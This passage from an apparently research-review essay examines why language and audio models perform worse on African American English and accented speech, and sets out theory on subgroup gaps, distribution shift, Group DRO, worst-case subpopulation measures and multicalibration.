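All 16 gaps favour SAE, which would be very unlikely if dialect made no difference. Their sizes are less certain. If a tenth of a model's results change between dialects, chance can shift a gap measured on 1,200 pairs by nearly 2 points either way, so ranking the models by gap size means little. The gaps are also more serious than they look for strong models, because these models make few errors to begin with. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 8.9% of questions wrong in SAE and 12.0% in AAE, about a third more errors.

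Before a language model processes text, a program called a *tokeniser* cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words or parts of words. For example, a tokeniser may keep "building" as a single token but split "buildin'" into three. Yang found that AAE text needed slightly more tokens per word than SAE with every tokeniser tested. Many researchers had assumed that this uneven splitting causes models to perform worse on AAE.

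To test that, Yang gave nine smaller models every question one character at a time, in both dialects. "Building" and "buildin'" then arrive in much the same form, so the accuracy gap should have shrunk if the splitting caused it. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's internal state at least 86% of the time, which is not a defect in itself, because a model needs to recognise a dialect to interpret it correctly. The accuracy results suggest that splitting at the time of use doesn't cause the gap, but all nine models had been trained on ordinary tokens, and uneven splitting during training could still have shaped what they learned about AAE.

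**Pretraining.** In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch, an algorithm computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make better predictions. If a model handled meaning independently of dialect, two versions of one question should push its parameters in similar directions. Yang measured this with the cosine similarity

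$$s_i = \cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{SAE}}),\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{AAE}})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's prediction error on a text and $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the gradient. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the directions have nothing in common.

The training signals from matching SAE and AAE questions had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated questions in SAE, so changing the dialect altered the signal more than changing the subject did. AAE was also harder for the nine models to predict, with a perplexity roughly 1.7 times as high as for SAE.

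The gradient result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it first appears. A model in pretraining learns to predict exact wording, so different wordings of a question will naturally produce different gradients. The unrelated questions came from the same benchmark, so they probably shared a lot of phrasing and layout. Yang's own comparisons support this reading. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE question gave a similarity of 0.36, about the same as AAE. Writing it in alternating capitals gave 0.29, even though the words were the same. Across the nine models, the similarity of a pair's gradients was almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with whether the model answered both versions correctly, so the gradients don't explain the accuracy gap.

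**Reward models.** After pretraining, developers commonly train a language model to produce responses that a *reward model* scores highly. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after the SAE question and after the AAE question. A reward model that judged only meaning would score both the same. Eight of the ten showed a statistically significant difference, but not in a consistent direction. Averaged over the ten, scores were higher for the SAE version of programming problems and the AAE version of logic and planning problems, and all the effects were small. The direction could also reverse with training. One 8B reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave higher scores for SAE when its developers built it on a plain pretrained model, and for AAE when they built it on a version already trained to follow instructions.

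Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a request for "the greatest thing ever". Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This may have little to do with dialect, since "Calculate" is an odd answer in any variety of English. The comparison of whole questions is more informative, and it gives no reason to expect training with these reward models to correct a gap left by pretraining.

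Yang concludes that the disadvantage enters at every stage. The experiments show differences at every stage, but Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the study therefore can't identify when the disparity arises.

### Is knowledge tied to wording?

A model that answers a question in SAE but fails on it in AAE has the knowledge but cannot use it in both dialects. This suggests that its answers depend partly on familiar wording instead of meaning. If so, the gap is a failure to generalise, as premise 2 requires, and other unfamiliar wording should cause errors too.

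Earlier work on translation and speech recognition had similar findings. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, compared about 30 dialects for each task. The best predictor of performance was how closely a dialect's vocabulary resembled the standard form's, with a correlation of 0.69 for translation into English. The wealth and number of its speakers were weak or inconsistent predictors. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore compared the dialect gap to "domain shift", another name for distribution shift. They also noticed that translation systems that did better on a standard dialect often had larger gaps, and concluded that more training data of the usual kind widens the gap.

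However, a model might also fail because it misreads a few particular constructions, a local fault like a misplaced vowel boundary. Pan and colleagues found some support for this when they applied grammar rules one at a time. Three rules caused much of the drop in accuracy: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a dog outside"), leaving out "is" before a noun, and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule accounted for 64% to 85% of the full dialect's effect in AAE, Appalachian and Southern English. But they chose these rules partly because the effects were large, and again counted only questions that the model had got right in SAE, where any small change will make some answers wrong. The loss from "y'all" also looks more like sensitivity to wording than a misreading, since it is hard to see how a model could misunderstand the word.

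If models did worse on AAE only because its wording is unfamiliar, typing errors that made a text equally hard to predict should do equal harm. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding errors to SAE questions until the questions had higher perplexity than the AAE versions. The two larger models they tried still did worse on AAE. Yang found much the same with nine models: AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while character noise lowered it by at most 1.2. So models have some difficulty with AAE beyond its rarity, unless the rewriting made the questions harder. Yang checked that dialect pairs keep their meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the texts, but only on two other collections, not on ReDial. Such summaries can also miss a small change that alters the answer.

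Some errors in ReDial are clearly misreadings. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function", followed by the name to use, as a general remark rather than an instruction to give the function that name. Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. Scores rose, but AAE scores stayed below SAE scores without rephrasing. If the models had understood the questions and only needed familiar wording to answer them, rephrasing should have helped more.

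A training experiment gives better evidence that part of the problem is general. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, gave Llama-2-7B extra pretraining on standard German, Italian and Arabic, using either clean text or text with letters randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped. They deliberately included no dialect text, yet scores on nine dialect tasks rose by an average of 2.8 points after training on clean text and 4.3 after training on misspelled text. Most of the gain therefore came from more training on the standard language. The misspellings helped most in German, where the dialects tested differed from the standard largely in spelling, and gave no extra benefit in Arabic, where grammar and vocabulary differ more. Training on random typos can thus improve a model's performance on a dialect, but apparently only to the extent that the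 dialect's differences from the standard resemble typos.

### Scale, reasoning and dialect training

Bigger models do not reliably have smaller dialect gaps. In Yang's results with reasoning, the gap was smaller in the larger Llama and Gemma models but bigger in the larger Qwen model. Very weak models can have small gaps because they fail in both dialects. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B solved 49% of the problems in SAE and 48% in AAE. A closely related model in Yang's study had one of the largest gaps, so the format of a test can matter as much as the model.

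General capability may matter more than size. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on official statistics about Nigeria in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Accuracy in Pidgin, a creole based on English, was less than 3 points lower than in English on average. In Yorùbá, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) lost between 14% and 35% of their English accuracy. Three others lost 67% to 88%, and Mistral Large 3 lost the most, despite its 675 billion parameters. The test used few questions, and Yorùbá is a separate language, so the result only hints that stronger models' knowledge depends less on the form in which it is expressed. Even the strongest models got most of the Nigerian questions wrong in English. Models can also fail a group because they never learned the relevant facts, and a paired test would not detect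 that gap.

Written reasoning has had mixed effects. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced GPT-4o's gap from 11.6 to 4.3 points but increased GPT-4's from 6.7 to 11.5. The gap was 2.6 points for o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. In Yang's study, reasoning raised the average SAE score from 51% to 77%, while the average gap stayed at about 3.5 points, so the models lost a smaller share of their correct answers in AAE when they reasoned. Reasoning may also make a model's own replies more standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found fewer AAE features in a Gemini model's replies with reasoning on than with it off, possibly because training data for reasoning is largely mathematics and code in standard English.

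Training on dialect is the most direct remedy. It can certainly teach a model to recognise dialects. After extra training by Oh and colleagues, a Qwen model's accuracy at naming the dialect of real texts rose from 39% to 58%. Understanding them equally well is harder. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three models on 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English and then taught them to follow instructions. They tested the models on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and on a rule-made AAE version of it:

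| Model | GLUE, before → after | AAE version, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at African American English. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its standard score fell, and Gemma's because both of its scores fell, the standard one by more.

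## When a gap is not a failure to generalise

The DiaLLM results showed that a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. A model with a large gap also isn't necessarily badly trained. Different faults can produce the same gap, and some have little to do with generalisation, so Premise 2, that a gap comes from a failure to generalise, doesn't always hold.

### Four causes of one gap

Four hypothetical systems screen recorded job interviews. Each passes 90% of good answers from most applicants, but only 80% of equally good answers from applicants with Belfast accents.

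- One has too little training data from the group. Its developers collected few recordings from Belfast, so it gets many of those applicants' words wrong.
- One relies on a shortcut. In its training data, most people who gave good answers ended their sentences on a falling pitch, and the system learned to reward that. In Belfast, ordinary statements often end on a rise.
- One receives poorer inputs. The Belfast applicants used a phone line that lost part of the sound, so their recordings contain less information.
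- One has learned a preference. Its developers trained it to reproduce the scores of human interviewers, who marked Belfast accents down.

An engineer who saw only the two pass rates could not tell these systems apart. But the systems would respond differently to more training data from Belfast, cleaner recordings, and a new task that only requires transcribing what the applicant said.

| Cause of the gap | More data from the group | Cleaner recordings | Transcription instead of scoring |
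|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Gap shrinks | Little change | Gap remains |
| Shortcut | Gap shrinks if good answers in the new data end on a rise | Little change | Gap disappears |
| Less information | Little change | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Learned preference | Gap remains if the same interviewers score the new data | Little change | Gap disappears |

The shortcut is the clearest case of brittleness, because a system that rewards falling pitch will also misjudge a nervous Londoner whose voice rises. A shortage of data may affect only the accent that lacks it. A bad phone line is evidence of brittleness only if people can make out words on it that the system can't. When the gap comes from the preference, the system is doing exactly what its training rewarded.

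A gap can have several of these causes at once, but there is evidence for some of them separately. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), small recognisers with extra training on African English reached competitive accuracy, as one would expect if the problem had been a shortage of data. Commercial systems did well on clean speech, but even then their accuracy varied a lot by country and subject matter.

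Sometimes missing information fully explains a gap. When a speaker who merges "pen" and "pin" reads one of these words from the list that Scott and colleagues used, even a human listener can only guess which it is. In other cases the speech contains the information, but the system fails to use it. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) compared Apple's Siri and Google Assistant with five expert human transcribers on non-native English. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, but the transcribers' accuracy did not.

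### Why the best possible predictor can have a gap

Even a flawless model can perform unequally. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Stephen Pfohl, Natalie Harris and colleagues, demonstrates this for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, such as whether a patient has a disease, from information $X$. The best possible predictor gives the true probability of the outcome,

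$$f^*(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

and no amount of extra training data can improve on it. Pfohl and colleagues examine four basic ways in which groups can differ:

- The groups have different inputs, but any given input implies the same probability in both. One group may simply include more borderline cases.
- People with the same inputs have different outcomes, because something that nobody recorded affects one group more.
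- The outcome is more common in one group.
- The outcome is equally common in both but appears differently in the inputs. Accents resemble this case, since the word is the same and the sound differs.

In none of these cases does the best possible prediction guarantee equal performance.

The settings of one of their simulations make a convenient example. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that half of group 1 has a disease but only a tenth of group 2. In both groups, a test reading averages 1 in people with the disease and −1 in people without it, and in each case the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If $\pi$ is the share of a group that has the disease, a patient with reading $x$ has the odds

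$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, e^{2x}.$$

To be right as often as possible, a doctor should diagnose the disease whenever these odds exceed 1, which means whenever $x > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. The cut-off is 0 for group 1 and 1.10 for group 2. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's group has to use the overall rate of 30%, which gives a single cut-off of 0.42. The results are:

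| Rule | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Cases found, group 1 | Cases found, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | 84% | 93% | 84% | 46% |
| One cut-off | 82% | 90% | 72% | 72% |

With separate cut-offs, the doctor makes as few errors as possible in each group. Yet accuracy is 9 points higher in group 2, while the share of cases found is 38 points higher in group 1, so the direction of the gap depends on the measure. The single cut-off is less accurate for both groups, although it looks fair because it finds the same share of cases in each. Whether a model performs equally across groups therefore doesn't establish whether it is a good model.

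All of this assumes that the data represents the population. In another simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. If half of each group really had the outcome, the share in the collected data would be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could fit that data perfectly and still underestimate the risk for everyone, especially in the second group, and a test set from the same source would not reveal the problem.

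They also tried their methods on census records from California. In one task a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and in the other whether a low-income person had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but made little difference to the income predictions. Differences in the other recorded facts, such as education and age, also explained more of the income gaps than of the insurance gaps. Gaps in the same population can therefore have different causes in different tasks.

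Less of this applies to accents than one might think, at least where people can do the task equally well for every group. Unavoidable error can't explain Siri's uneven transcripts if human transcribers had no such difficulty with the same kind of speech. Also, unlike in the disease example, a recording usually reveals the speaker's group. Pfohl and colleagues find that when two groups' inputs barely overlap, the best single model does as well for each group as separate models would. So a recogniser with enough data and capacity should be able to transcribe one strong accent well without doing worse on another. Their proof covers yes-or-no outcomes, not transcripts, but it supports premise 2 for many accent gaps in speech recognition.

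### Accurate transcripts and lower ratings

*The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study from the EMNLP 2026 language technology conference, presents a harder case. It gave four audio models (language models that accept recordings as input) the voices of people with five accents, all reading the same scripts. The models rated Chinese and Nigerian speakers lowest, although they transcribed the words accurately. The fixed scripts rule out a difference in content, as pairs of questions in two dialects do, and the accurate transcripts make it unlikely that the models had failed to recognise the words.

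*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examines the advice that speech models give to speakers with six different accents. Two of the models transcribed all six accents about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, but their answers varied in helpfulness. In LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points lower for Eastern European accents than for Southern British ones. In Qwen3-Omni, which had the best scores overall, the largest difference between accents was only 0.14 points. When a language model compared pairs of answers, those given to Eastern European speakers lost to those for every other accent and won just 31.6% of their comparisons. The difference was in substance rather than manners, since 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties.

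In that study's third method, however, the judge picked the best and worst answers from larger sets, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. Small differences may show up only in direct comparisons, but a finding that depends on the scoring method is not yet secure. The researchers asked 18 people to check the judge's decisions, which gives some protection against bias in those decisions.

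The size of a gap can also depend on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measures how far the answers of 12 audio models shift with the speaker's accent. On recordings from 24 non-native speakers, the average shift was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. On a different collection of accents, advice again had the largest effect and candidate review the smallest, and the models ranked similarly (correlation 0.76). Poor speech recognition alone would not easily explain a fourfold difference between tasks. But advice leaves a model much more freedom than a review does, and a shift in the answers doesn't always disadvantage the speaker.

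### When the question has a right answer

Multiple-choice tests don't depend on ratings. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned 400 questions into speech in English, Chinese and Korean, with several accents of each language, and tested nine audio models on them. On the English questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80% to 82% right whether the voice was American, British or Indian. Its highest score, for an American male voice, was only eight questions better than its lowest, and among female voices it scored slightly lower with the American accent than with the other two.

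Reading out the four options in reverse order did more harm. It lowered Gemini's accuracy in every language and accent, by between 0.5 and 6.75 points. Wei and colleagues also measured how the spread of a model's answers changed from one accent to another. For question $q$ and accent $l$, let $H_q^{l}$ be the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it picks all four equally often. Their measure averages the differences over all pairs of the $L$ accents:

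$$\mathrm{APES}_q = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| H_q^{l_i} - H_q^{l_j} \right|.$$

For Gemini on the English questions, the average effect was 0.060 for accent and 0.101 for the order of the options. Speaking the questions instead of typing them roughly doubled the effect of order across the three languages, from 0.085 to 0.173. A model with almost no accent gap can therefore still be fragile in a way that an accent test would not detect.

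These results fit the idea that accent affects judgements more than comprehension, but they do not establish it for the University of Washington's models. Wei and colleagues did not test Chinese or Nigerian accents in English. Most of their voices were synthetic, and Google's software may well produce milder accents than real people have, but the pattern was much the same when they cloned the voices of three real speakers, one for each English accent. Accuracy can also stay similar across accents while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Agreement between a model's answers in different accents was only moderate to substantial.

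### Inherited prejudice or misplaced inference

Human listeners also rate accented speech lower. Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) asked 153 people to rate how employable 30 voices sounded. Women with non-Anglo accents got the lowest ratings and Anglo women the highest, above Anglo men (*Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, ANU). In a controlled experiment described in Harvard Business Review (2026), accented speech took more effort to follow and made the speaker seem less warm and trustworthy. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic speech, listeners judged how similar voices and accents sounded, and gave higher scores to genuine recordings of speakers who shared their accent. Developers who train a model on ratings like these also train it on the raters' preferences.

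Write $q$ for the quality of what someone says and $b_a$ for the penalty that raters attach to accent $a$. Their scores are $r = q - b_a$. If a recording $x$ reveals the accent, the best prediction of the score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[q \mid x] - b_a.$$

A model that learns this has generalised well, because it correctly predicts how the same raters would score speakers outside the training data. Training on more of their scores will only make its estimate of the penalty more precise. The developers wanted $q$ but trained the model on $r$, so the fault is in their choice of target, not in how the model generalises. On this account, the low ratings are seriously unfair, but they are not evidence of brittleness.

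However, a model could learn the same penalty from fair raters. Suppose many of the Chinese speakers in the training data were beginners in English who gave short, simple answers. They would deserve their lower scores, and a Chinese accent would help to predict those scores. When every speaker reads the same script, the accent no longer predicts a simpler answer. A model that still marks speakers down for the accent is using a shortcut, and premise 2 applies to it.

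Developers of general-purpose audio models may never have trained them to rate speakers, so the penalty could come from written text. Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, gave GPT-4 four news texts in both standard English and Nigerian English. It rated the Nigerian versions less professional and described local features as "informalities" or "errors". Four texts are far too few to show how common this is, but they show that the penalty can occur without audio. If an audio model has learned the same prejudice from text and applies it to a Nigerian voice reading standard English, it has also extended that prejudice to speech that doesn't contain the supposed errors.

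The University of Washington result fits all of these accounts, because each predicts lower ratings for identical words. Human prejudice of this kind is common enough that inheritance is a likely explanation, perhaps the most likely. But until someone distinguishes inheritance from a shortcut, the result should not count as evidence for premise 2.

### Telling the causes apart

The obvious way to test for a shortage of data is to add more training recordings from the group. If the gap closes steadily as they are added, a shortage is a good explanation, but the more varied data may instead have stopped the model from relying on a shortcut. A gap that remains is also ambiguous, because the new recordings may be as poor as the old ones or have the same prejudiced scores.

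Researchers can test whether one group's inputs carry less information by recording everyone with the same equipment and asking human listeners to do the same task as the model. Using different equipment can be misleading, as the Princeville tapes showed. If listeners do equally well on both groups, the inputs contain the information needed. If listeners also do worse on the group the model struggles with, the result is less conclusive, because they may not know the accent either.

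Pfohl and colleagues offer a statistical version of this test for cases where nobody can equalise the inputs. They reweight the whole population so that it matches the subgroup on some chosen feature, such as the difficulty of the recordings, and then compare the two:

$$T_a = \text{performance on subgroup } a \;-\; \text{performance on the reweighted population}.$$

If $T_a$ is close to zero, the chosen feature accounts for the gap, but the model may still generalise poorly. If it does badly on difficult recordings because it was trained on too few of them, it will do equally badly on those from either group. The gap will then seem to come from the recordings, even though better training could have reduced it. The method also requires enough similar cases in both groups, which may not exist for a strong accent.

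The best way to detect a preference is to change the task. Researchers can have the model transcribe a set of recordings, then use the same recordings to ask it questions with fixed answers and to have it rate the speakers. A gap that appears only in the ratings is unlikely to come from misheard words. But an accurate transcript shows only that the model can recover the words, not that it used them in its rating. The test also can't distinguish a preference from a shortcut that affects only ratings. Speakers also have to say the same words for their ratings to be comparable. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had language models score transcripts of real job interviews from different cultural settings. The applicants gave different answers, so a difference in their scores could reflect the answers as well as bias.

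Making the model transcribe the speech first and then work only from the text removes the accent. When Wei and colleagues did this with two models, the answers varied less with accent. Gemini's answers also varied less when it reasoned step by step. If a rating gap disappears when the model works only from a transcript, the gap must have come from the sound. It could still have come from unfamiliar audio, a shortcut or a prejudice, and the transcript also leaves out things that a rating might properly depend on, such as emphasis.

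Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, paired identical audio with different faces. In English-language settings, most of the closed commercial models showed reverse linguistic stereotyping, in which a judge evaluates the same speech differently because of who seems to be speaking. Because the audio was identical, neither bad recordings nor unfamiliar vowels can explain the difference. But a model could have this bias about faces without penalising an accent when it receives only audio.

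None of these checks distinguishes an inherited prejudice from a shortcut. To do that, researchers would have to retrain a model on recordings in which people with every accent read the same scripts, scored by the original raters. If the raters were fair, accent would no longer predict the score and the penalty should disappear, but if they were prejudiced, it should remain. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model whose training data is secret, and nobody can run it on a model that wasn't trained on ratings, because it has no original raters.

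## How subgroup gaps relate to distribution shift in theory

A subgroup gap predicts exactly what happens under subpopulation shift, when only the subgroups' proportions change. The prediction is simple arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the gap, whether a bad phone line or a shortcut. Premise 3, that a gap predicts failures under *other* shifts, is a much stronger claim and has much weaker theoretical support.

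### Changing the mix

Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $R_g$ the model's error rate on that group. The average error is a weighted sum:

$$R(p) = \sum_g p_g R_g.$$

Suppose 90% of users belong to group A, where the error rate is 5%, and 10% to group B, where it is 25%. The average error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If the groups become equal in size, the average rises to 15%. Changing the group proportions can't raise it above 25%, because an average can't be larger than its largest component.

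For two groups, the change in average error when B's share moves from $p_B$ to $q_B$ is

$$R(q) - R(p) = (q_B - p_B)(R_B - R_A).$$

The last factor, the gap, is the rate at which average error rises as group B's share grows. In the example, B's share rises by 40 percentage points and the gap is 20 points, so average error rises by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. If there were no gap, changing the mix of groups would not change average error.

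This works only if the model and the inputs within each group stay the same. Retraining on a different mix of groups changes the group errors. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated this with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They used two large and two small groups, and tested on equal numbers from all four. When the large groups supplied 90% of the labelled examples, mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

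The cause was visible inside the model. TabPFN classifies a new case by a weighted vote of the labelled examples, with more weight on those that resemble it. In the median case from a large group, 97% of the weight fell on examples from the same group, compared with 23% in the median case from a small group. Other groups' examples therefore mostly decided the answer for the small-group case. Retraining 0.016% of the model's parameters raised the small-group figure to 56%.

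### Training for the worst group

If the worst group's error is the ceiling for every mixture, developers can try to lower the ceiling directly. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaces the usual average with the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

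Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs and answers in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong output. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of the groups with high losses, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total loss.

Sagawa and colleagues tried this on three tasks with known shortcuts. One was the waterbird task. Another was recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. These are the accuracies on new examples:

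| Task | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, average | Group DRO with early stopping, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Contradiction | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Their first attempt, without early stopping, barely helped on two of the three tasks. Standard training had already produced models that classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in *every* group, so Group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. The gap appeared only on new examples. In the hair colour task, the model had in effect memorised the small, worst-performing group. It fitted that group's training photographs almost perfectly but misclassified most new photographs from the group. This bears on premise 2 because it is direct evidence that some gaps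 are failures to generalise. Group DRO closed much of the gap only once the researchers stopped training before the model could fit every training example.

The raw gap is the right quantity for predicting the effect of a new mix, but training on it can give weight to the wrong groups. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found this in *CTC-DRO*, where the groups were languages. A common training loss for speech recognisers tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so Group DRO gave it extra weight, even though it was one of the languages the recognisers handled best. Ideally, the loss would count only errors above each group's unavoidable minimum, but that minimum is hard to estimate for speech. Bartelds and colleagues instead matched the length of audio from each language and slowed the growth of large weights, which cut the error rate of the worst-performing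 language by up to 47.1%.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Group DRO protects only the groups that somebody has named. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation above a chosen size. Let $Z$ be a set of recorded attributes, such as age, accent and recording length, and let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's average loss on cases with those attributes. For a minimum share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst-case loss is

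$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[\mu(Z)],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. This looks like an impossible search, but it has a simple solution: rank the cases by $\mu(Z)$ and average over the worst share $\alpha$. If $q(u)$ is the value of $\mu(Z)$ that a share $u$ of cases do not exceed, then

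$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(1-t)\,dt.$$

Investors use the same formula to measure the average loss on their worst days.

A gap between two named groups can understate the problem. Suppose a recogniser's users are young or old and have accent A or B, with a quarter of users in each of the four combinations. The error rate is 25% for old speakers with accent B and 5% for everyone else, so the average is 10%. Comparing the accents gives error rates of 5% and 15%, and so does comparing the ages, so either audit would report a gap of 10 points. But $W_{0.25}$ is 25%, which is 20 points above everyone else's error rate.

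The measure also gives a *certificate of robustness*. A developer sets a maximum acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ and finds the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case is still acceptable:

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\,\}.$$

In the example, $W_\alpha$ is 5% + 5%/$\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.25. If the developer will accept an error rate of up to 15%, then $\alpha^*$ is 0.5. Every subpopulation that includes at least half the users has an acceptable error rate, but some smaller ones do not. A smaller $\alpha^*$ means a more robust model.

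Developers don't have to decide in advance which groups matter, but they must still choose and record the attributes in $Z$, which can include continuous ones such as speaking rate. They can't observe $\mu(Z)$ directly, so they have to train a second model to predict the first model's loss from $Z$, and the estimate will be poor if the second model is poor.

Li, Namkoong and Xia applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. The error also varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age or race alone.

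Choosing too many attributes makes $W_\alpha$ redundant. At the extreme, $Z$ identifies each individual case, and the worst subpopulation is the set of cases the model got wrong. Any model with a 7% error rate then has a worst 7% on which it is always wrong, so $W_\alpha$ depends only on the average. The strong reading needs a measure that adds something to the average, so the subpopulations have to be coarser than individuals.

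Something like this may explain a result in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022). They compared 17 kinds of model in more than 340,000 configurations on eight tabular datasets, and found no consistent relationship between accuracy measures and a tail measure that ranks individual cases. They also found that ordinary decision-tree ensembles, trained only to reduce average loss, generally did as well on the worst group as Group DRO and methods designed for fairness.

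Li, Namkoong and Xia also ran a small test that comes close to the strong reading. They tested four models that identify land use in satellite photographs. On photographs taken by 2013, two had the same accuracy (61%) and average loss (2.78). One was a standard network called DenseNet, and the other was based on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. The CLIP-based model had a much lower estimated loss on small subpopulations. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, its accuracy was 56% and DenseNet's was 53%. For Africa, where every model did worst, the figures were 38% and 33%.

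Two models with the same average performance had different worst-case performance, and the one with the better worst case held up better on later photographs. However, the comparison covered very few models, and the researchers had included the CLIP-based one because earlier work had found it robust. The later photographs also showed the same categories of land use, so part of the shift may have been a change in the mix.

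### Being right on average in every group

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have produced a different kind of guarantee. A predictor's estimates can be right on average over a whole population while being too high for one group and too low for another. *Multicalibration* requires them to be right on average in every one of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. In the version that Kim, Kern and colleagues use in *Universal adaptability* (2022), a predictor $f$ meets the requirement if

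$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_s[\,c(X)\,(Y - f(X))\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

Here $s$ is the source population, $Y$ is an outcome such as death within 15 years, and $c(X)$ sets how much each person counts towards a group. The researchers prove that a predictor with this property can estimate the average outcome in populations that played no part in its training. The main idea takes one line. Let $w(X)$ be how many times more common people with characteristics $X$ are in the target population $t$ than in the source. Then

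$$\mathbb{E}_t[Y] - \mathbb{E}_t[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_s[\,w(X)\,(Y - f(X))\,].$$

The left side is the error of the estimate. If $w$ belongs to the collection $\mathcal{C}$, multicalibration keeps the right side, and therefore the error, to at most $\varepsilon$.

The result requires that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of the outcome in both populations. The collection must also contain a reweighting close to the real one, since the error grows with the mismatch between the two. The guarantee covers the average over a population, not the predictions for individuals.

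Kim, Kern and colleagues tested multicalibration on two American health surveys. In the survey they trained on, 27.7% of people died within 15 years, against 17.6% in the target survey. An ordinary predictor's estimate of the target survey's death rate was off by 1.1 percentage points, and a multicalibrated predictor's by 0.5. Multicalibration reduced the error from 6.0 to 1.8 points for people aged 18 to 24, but increased it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for people over 75. In a second test, on voting, they created artificial shifts. A predictor multicalibrated on groups defined by decision trees did well when a decision tree generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a different formula did.

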